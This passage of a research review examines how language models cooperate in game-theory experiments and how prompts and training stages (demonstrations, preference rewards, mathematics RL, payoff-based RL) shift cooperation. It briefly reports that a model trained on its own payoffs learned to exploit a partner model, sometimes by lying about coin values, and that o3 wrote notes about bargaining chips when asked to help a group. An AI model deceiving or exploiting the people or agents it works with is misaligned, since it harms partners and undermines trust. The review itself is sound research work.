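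### Partners who reason alike

A prompt can also change what a self-interested player should do without changing the payoffs or offering a contract. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0 to 100 per cent. The models played *CoopEval*'s one-shot prisoner's dilemma and again had to maximise their own points. Each gave ten responses at every level of similarity.

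When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) went from never cooperating at 0 per cent similarity to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and first reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of responses when similarity was 80 per cent, but it never cooperated at 100 per cent.

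Many of the models treated the score as the probability s that the partner would make the same choice. If the partner otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half. The threshold is the same if the partner otherwise cooperates. GPT-5.4 mini instead treated the partner's choice as fixed, as standard game theory does, and concluded that defecting was better even against an identical partner. Both groups reasoned about their own payoff, and hardly any models mentioned the welfare of both players. The difference in how they understood the situation is enough to explain their choices, without assuming any difference in generosity.

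More reasoning did not simply produce more defection. Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of reasoning effort, from none to high, and found the same overall pattern at each. At low effort, cooperation rose gradually with similarity. At high effort, Gemini switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating at 50 per cent similarity, the calculated threshold. When a partner's cooperation was worth 3 points more, the threshold fell to 20 per cent, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower similarity scores.

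Other results are harder to explain as careful calculation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Claude stopped cooperating and Gemma cooperated only with a partner described as 0 per cent different. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which could not predict a partner's choice. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored those scores.

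Kundu and colleagues also had five of the models play one another using real scores, calculated from how often the models gave the same answers to test questions. With scores from moral questions, the models earned an average of 1.73 points, which corresponds to a cooperation rate of 73 per cent. The rate was 2 per cent with scores from a very difficult academic exam, on which the models often disagreed.

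The models cooperated less in the three-player public goods game. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42 per cent of the time and Claude never contributed, although Gemini still contributed at high rates from 60 per cent similarity. The threshold is also one half in this game. A player gives up half a point by contributing and gets back half a point for each partner who also contributes, so the player expects to gain if each partner is more likely than not to do the same. A model that cooperates at 70 per cent similarity in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the public goods game therefore either miscalculated or was more cautious with two partners.

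## Which stage of training changes cooperation

A prompt, a contract or a new partner can change a model's choices without changing its weights. Training changes the weights, so it could make the model more or less inclined to cooperate in every game it plays afterwards. Measuring that effect requires comparing the same model before and after the training, which most of the experiments described so far don't do.

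### What each comparison can identify

Li and Shirado compared how often Qwen3 and Claude cooperated with thinking mode on and off. Because the model's weights are the same in both conditions, this comparison measures how longer deliberation changes cooperation in a model that has already had reasoning training. It does not measure the effect of the training itself.

A chat model and a separately released reasoning model differ in both their weights and their deliberation. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it wrote 15 steps, while o1 contributed in 20 per cent. If written steps are a fair substitute for o1's hidden reasoning, deliberation accounts for 63 of the 76 points between GPT-4o and o1, and the change of weights for 13. But if o1 would have contributed in, say, 25 per cent of trials without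 reasoning, the change of weights accounts for 71 points and deliberation for 5. Both calculations are valid, because deliberation may affect the two sets of weights differently. The change of weights also includes everything else that OpenAI altered between the two releases.

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved between training stages. A researcher can give two successive checkpoints the same prompt and measure the change in cooperation, C(after, d) − C(before, d). This difference measures the combined effect of that stage's data, method and length. To find out which of these matters, the researcher has to train several copies of one checkpoint, changing only one thing between them, such as the reward, and repeat each run because identical setups can produce different results by chance.

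### Seven lineages before and after post-training

*Coopshift* compares three checkpoints from each of seven model lineages: the base model, the same model after training on demonstrations, and the model after further preference or reward training. In six lineages, this last step used human preferences or a substitute for them. Only DeepSeekMath's used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the averages mostly reflect how developers train chat models.

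Each checkpoint played copies of itself for 200 rounds in seven games. Three were the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. The fourth was a donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the others. The other three were a shared-resource game, in which players take a little or a lot from a common stock; the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost; and the assurance game, in which a project pays off only if enough players join it.

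The prompt told the models to aim for high points over the long run, stated a 99 per cent chance of another round, and showed either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. At every training stage, the models followed the same instruction to write a rationale before choosing, although the rationales may have differed in length and quality.

Each figure below is the average cooperation rate with 40 rounds visible, taken across the seven lineages and four values of the game's main payoff setting. For the traveller's dilemma, it is the average claim on a scale from 0 (lowest allowed) to 100 (highest).

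| Game | Base | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 58.2 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| Donation | 53.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 |
| Shared resource | 64.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 75.6 | 46.9 | 39.7 |
| Assurance | 86.8 | 76.4 | 78.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma (claim) | 39.5 | 67.1 | 61.6 |

Cooperation fell in all five two-option games, mostly during training on demonstrations. It rose in the traveller's dilemma, where trained models named higher prices, the more cooperative choice.

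The trained models also earned fewer points in the public goods and donation games, because every contribution there adds to the group's total. Their instructions were to earn points over the long run, and a 99 per cent chance of another round is enough for self-interested players to sustain full cooperation at every setting tested. In the least favourable donation game, the others gain only 1.1 times what the giver gives up, so full cooperation requires a 91 per cent chance of another round (1/1.1). A calculating player could have earned more than the trained models did, so "calculated greed" is a poor description of the result.

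The averages hide large differences between lineages. These are the rates for the two games closest to those in the earlier sections, rounded to whole percentages:

| Lineage | Public goods: base | Demonstrations | Last | Donation: base | Demonstrations | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 | 96 | 9 | 4 |
| Tülu 3 | 98 | 38 | 30 | 89 | 14 | 6 |
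| Zephyr | 48 | 54 | 89 | 48 | 27 | 15 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16 | 53 | 41 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Olmo 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average fall in the public goods game comes entirely from the three lineages whose base models contributed nearly every time. In the other four, training on demonstrations raised the average contribution rate from about 28 to 38 per cent. Because there are only seven lineages and they differ this much, the 95 per cent interval for the average change is wide, from a fall of 58 points to a rise of 17. The donation game shows a more consistent fall, in six of the seven lineages, but the interval is still wide, from a fall of 79 points to a fall of 1.

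### Whether base models have a disposition to cooperate

A base model with a cooperation rate of 50 or 100 per cent may not be following the rules of the game at all. If it picks an option more or less at random, or always picks the same position in the list, its rate doesn't describe a disposition that later training could weaken. If a model is disposed to cooperate, its rate should at least depend on how much it gives up by cooperating and on whether the game rewards cooperation.

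Most of the base models fail the first of these tests. When the marginal per-capita return in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a player's net loss from contributing tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 of the endowment. Yet the fitted contribution rates of five of the seven base models changed by no more than 0.3 points. Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, contributed 47.9, 47.9, 48.8 and 47.9 per cent of the time at the four settings.

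InternLM2's base model does not distinguish between the games. It chose the cooperative action between 36 and 44 per cent of the time in each of the five two-option games, including the assurance game, where joining is the best choice if the others join. After training on demonstrations, it joined the assurance project 67 per cent of the time and donated in the donation game 31 per cent of the time. The trained model cooperates less in the donation game, but it has also begun to distinguish between the games.

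SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99 per cent of the time in all five games, but in the traveller's dilemma it made the competitive choice, claiming about 4 on the 100-point scale, close to the minimum. A model that always picked the first listed action would produce these results if the lists began with the cooperative action and the lowest claim. If the base model was doing this, the later drop in cooperation from 100 to 38 per cent in the public goods game would mean that the model had started responding to the content of the prompt.

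Two base models pass both tests, at least in part. Olmo 3's base model volunteered 83 per cent of the time when volunteering reduced its payoff slightly and 30 per cent when it reduced it a lot, the largest response to payoffs of any checkpoint in these games. It joined the assurance project 96 per cent of the time but gave in only 2 per cent of donation decisions. Qwen3-8B-Base, from which Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade, joined the project almost every time and gave in 1 per cent of donation decisions. These two are the most recent of the seven base models and seem to understand the games best, and they defect in the donation game before any post-training.

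The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models may not reflect only ordinary human writing. Olmo 3's pretraining data includes instructions and worked reasoning, so its base model may already have learned some of what other developers teach later. Qwen3's may be similar.

### The effect of a longer history

The main result of *Coopshift* compares cooperation when players can see 2 past rounds with cooperation when they can see 40. With the longer history, average cooperation across the six two-option games, including the trust game, was lower by 1.2 points for base models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations and 10.9 points at the last checkpoint. Training therefore enlarged the fall by about 10 points, and about 7 of those were already present before any preference or reward training. The remaining 2.8 points could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall 6.9 points larger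 to one 1.2 points smaller.

A base model that ignores the prompt cannot react to a longer history, so the effect of history length will almost inevitably grow with later training. But the effect also grew in models whose base version does respond to the game. With the longer history, Olmo 3's cooperation rose by 1.7 points at the base stage and fell by 13.5 after demonstrations. Nemotron's fell by 6.0 points at the base stage and by 10.9 after demonstrations. InternLM2 is the exception, with a fall of 7.6 points at the base stage and less than 3 at both later stages. InternLM2's base model is therefore not simply choosing at random, although it may be continuing the pattern of moves in the prompt regardless of payoffs.

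Working out how much of the game remains does not seem to be why the trained models cooperate less. In a separate test, the researchers gave all the checkpoints the same invented records and told them either that this was the final round or that another round was 99 per cent likely. Contributions in the public goods game averaged 73.7 per cent in the final round and 73.2 per cent otherwise. A self-interested player would contribute nothing in a final round. The models gave only their choice in this test, without a rationale, and the partners cooperated at least part of the time in five of the seven invented patterns of play, which may be why contributions were so much higher than in actual play.

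Preference training raised contributions in one-shot public goods games. The last checkpoint contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the one trained only on demonstrations, with an interval from about 2 to 15. Over 200 rounds, the last checkpoint contributed 0.8 points less. An experimenter who tested only one-shot games would have concluded that preference training makes models more cooperative.

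### Two lineages trained on mathematics

Reinforcement learning for mathematics is the stage most similar to the training that produces reasoning models. *Coopshift* includes two model lineages that went through it, with conflicting results on cooperation.

DeepSeekMath's contributions in the public goods game fell from 36 to 4 per cent at this stage. Its cooperation also fell from 59 to 22 per cent in the shared-resource game, from 41 to 14 in the volunteer's dilemma, from 9 to 4 in the donation game and from 82 to 75 in the assurance game. The average fall across the five games was about 22 percentage points.

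For Nemotron-Cascade, the researchers tested seven successive checkpoints, four of them later than the one in the main comparison. The table gives the average percentage of cooperation in the same five games.

| Checkpoint | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 55.4 | 53.8 | 46.0 |
| Demonstrations | 39.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| Reward for human preference | 55.9 | 58.3 | 38.6 |
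| Reward for following instructions | 67.1 | 64.5 | 53.1 |
| Reward for correct mathematics | 65.8 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Reward for code that passes tests | 61.4 | 60.6 | 53.4 |
| Reward for repairing software | 62.4 | 62.1 | 52.0 |

The largest changes in cooperation came from training on demonstrations, preferences and instruction-following, before the three technical stages that ended training. Together, those technical stages lowered one-shot cooperation by 4.7 points, too much to be sampling noise, but lowered cooperation with a long history by only 1.1 points. The mathematics stage changed cooperation by about a point in either direction, which is within the variation between runs. The finished model cooperated more than its base model in all three settings.

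Many things could explain the disagreement. DeepSeekMath is a specialised mathematics model whose reward training followed directly after demonstrations, whereas Nemotron first went through two stages that rewarded helpful or obedient answers. Training for one narrow purpose may also have damaged DeepSeekMath's grasp of other tasks, and its play in the volunteer's dilemma points that way. At the cheapest setting, a volunteer pays one eighth of the benefit B. DeepSeekMath's final model volunteered in 16.5 per cent of decisions, so with three players, at most 49.5 per cent of rounds had a volunteer. The average player earned at most

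0.495B − 0.165 × 0.125B ≈ 0.47B

per round. By volunteering every time, a player would have been sure of 0.875B. The model was refusing to cooperate at its own expense, which neither selfishness nor better reasoning explains.

In the paper's shared-resource game, the final model cooperated about 9 per cent of the time at both the weakest and the strongest temptation to take more, but about 35 per cent at the two settings in between. The payoffs can't explain this pattern. An appendix uses an older list of settings that lacks the two middle ones, so the researchers may have run those two separately, with some other difference between the batches. The unexplained 26-point difference is larger than many of the effects in this literature.

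### What a reward pushes a model towards

Reward training could lower cooperation directly, if the reward is the model's own payoff in a game. Take one round of the public goods game with an endowment of 100 and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. If the model contributes with probability p, and K others contribute on average, its expected payoff is

J(p) = 100(1 − p) + 50p + 50K = 100 − 50p + 50K.

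The expected payoff J falls linearly by 50 points as p goes from 0 to 1, whatever the other players do, so training that raises J lowers p.

DeepSeek-R1's training used group-based scoring, which compares each attempt at a prompt with the other attempts in its group. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the same prompt with the same partners, contributing its points in 12 and keeping them in 4, and earns 50 more points each time it keeps them. Each attempt that kept the points then scores about +1.73, and each contribution scores about −0.58. Right and wrong answers get the same scores when 4 of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem are correct. The scores would also be the same if keeping the points earned only one point more, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the difference.

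Training copies of one model against each other still pushes them away from contributing. If all four players contribute with the same probability p, each earns 100 + 100p, which rises with p. But ordinary reinforcement learning credits each move with that player's own payoff and treats the other players' moves as given, so the slope of the payoff with respect to a player's own probability of contributing is still −50. Rewarding the group's total instead makes the slope positive, because each contribution adds 100 points to that total.

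Rewarding correct mathematics may change cooperation, but only as a side effect, because the reward does not depend directly on p. To first order, a training step of size η on any reward J changes p by η∇p · ∇J, where the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. If J is the model's own payoff in the game above, then ∇J = −50∇p and the change is −50η|∇p|², which is never positive. If J is accuracy in mathematics, the change is η∇p · ∇J_math, which can be positive, negative or zero. The sign depends on which weights affect both tasks and how, so there is no reason to expect the same side effect in every model.

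### Training on payoffs, textbook problems and moral rules

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own payoffs in three repeated two-player games. In one, a prisoner's dilemma with the actions labelled A and B, all the models initially earned more than they would from mutual defection, but their earnings gradually fell to that level. The same happened in the other two games, except that the Qwen models briefly improved.

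In the third game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth 10 each to one of them and 1 each to the other. Both earn the most over time if the coins go to whoever values them more. Qwen 2.5 models trained on their own payoffs earned 27.5 points a round when they played each other. Those trained on the two players' combined payoffs earned 49.9, close to the maximum. But when one of each kind played together, the model trained on combined payoffs earned 17.5 and the other earned 50.6.

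The one-shot derivation does not strictly apply to repeated games, where a partner can answer a defection. Whether a selfish reward teaches defection there depends on the partner, as a further experiment confirmed. Piche and colleagues first trained a model to reciprocate, by replacing its usual score for a move with

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k)A₁(k),

where A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected the move is for the model and for its partner, the sum covers earlier rounds k, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. When the model has been doing well, the extra term favours moves that help the partner, and when it has been doing badly, moves that hurt. A second model, trained purely on its own payoff against this fixed partner, learned to cooperate. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the same selfish training taught a model to exploit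 it, sometimes by lying about which player valued the coins more.

In the experiment, eight runs meant to teach reciprocity differed only in their random seed, yet two ended in greedy play, which suggests that a fair comparison needs several runs. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) likewise reports that language models can learn to steer how an opponent learns, towards either exploitation or mutual benefit.

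Developers rarely reward reasoning models for their payoffs in games, but may train them on economics problems. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such problems in *Reasoning Like an Economist*. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, trained it on 868 worked solutions, and then rewarded it for correct answers to 1,800 questions on topics such as equilibrium and bias. The model never played a game during training. Afterwards, two copies of it reached a Nash equilibrium in 69 per cent of trials across ten games, up from 59 per cent.

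That increase is weak evidence about cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the one clear dilemma, cooperation had almost no room to fall, because both copies defected in 19 of 20 trials before the economics training and in all 20 afterwards. In the stag hunt, a game like the assurance game, an equilibrium can be cooperative, and the rate of equilibrium play rose from 50 to 60 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found that a tendency towards equilibrium play carried over from textbook questions to games.

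Training can also aim for cooperation directly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on demonstrations of the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one version on those calculated for a purely self-interested player and the other on those for a moral player. Demonstrations can thus push a model towards defection just as a reward based on payoffs can. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that rewarding utilitarian or duty-based reasoning shifted a model's answers to moral dilemmas it had not seen in training, though these were not cooperation games. Rewarding virtue ethics worked less well. A related-work review in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral training can increase cooperation but leave a model easier to exploit, as happened to the models trained on combined payoffs.

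### Explanations for lower cooperation in reasoning models

Li and Shirado suggest, but did not test, that reasoning models inherit a zero-sum outlook from academic-style exams as well as competitive games. A mathematics problem has no opponent, and the answer is right or wrong regardless of how anyone else does. Under DeepSeek's method, the scores within a group of attempts sum to zero, so an attempt gains only by beating the average. But the model cannot see the other attempts or make them worse, so it has no opportunity to learn rivalry from them.

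The hypothesis also fits their results badly. The dictator game is the only one in which each point the partner gets is a point the model loses, yet o1 gave away 42 per cent there and defected in most prisoner's dilemmas, where both players could have gained by cooperating. The newer reasoning models tested by de Melo and colleagues cooperated almost every time when cooperating was in their interest. The best evidence for a competitive outlook comes from a single model, o3, which wrote notes about bargaining chips in a task that asked it to help the group.

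Perhaps reasoning models are better at recalling and applying textbook game theory. This would explain why they defect in dilemmas but cooperate in games that reward cooperation, and why o1-mini often appeals to Nash equilibrium. It would also fit the base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3, which join assurance projects and refuse donations without any post-training. On this account, training makes the model draw on what economists have written about games more than on how people play them. Since textbooks are also human writing, the model would still be using what it learned from people.

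The idea that trained models are applying game theory explains their defection in one-shot games fairly well but hardly explains their repeated play. In theory, a 99 per cent chance of another round can sustain cooperation, but the trained models in *Coopshift* mostly failed to sustain it. The textbook answer to the traveller's dilemma is the lowest claim, yet claims rose after training in six of the seven lineages. The exception was Nemotron, whose average claim fell from 58 to 25 after training on demonstrations that included a good deal of reasoning. However, the same demonstrations raised its contributions in the public goods game from 16 to 53 per cent.

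Another possible explanation is that chat training makes models unusually generous and reasoning training then reduces that generosity. The high cooperation of early chat models is consistent with the first part, as is the rise in one-shot contributions after preference training. In Nemotron, the rewards for preference and instruction-following together raised one-shot cooperation by 27 points. The three technical stages that followed lowered it by fewer than 5 points in total. This fall is consistent with the second part of the explanation, but it is far too small to turn a cooperative model into one that always defects. DeepSeekMath had no preference training before its rewards for mathematics, so its much larger fall in cooperation can't be a loss of generosity learned from preference training.

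How well models predict people's choices is indirect evidence about which stage of training changes cooperation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the choices people made. Base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did better than nearly all of their trained versions. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both gaps are small and the difference between them is even smaller, so most of the movement away from human choices seems to come with post-training in general. Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

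A model can become less like people without cooperating less. People contribute about 38 per cent of their endowment in public goods games, so a base model that contributes every time is further from human behaviour than a trained one that contributes 38 per cent of the time, as SmolLM2's trained version did. Binz and colleagues averaged over hundreds of experiments, most of which had nothing to do with cooperation, and the loss of similarity to people was largest in tasks on language and reasoning. They also found that training can make a model more like people. Centaur, a model trained further on records of human choices, predicted people better than before, by 0.28 standard deviations, in experiments that were not part of its training.
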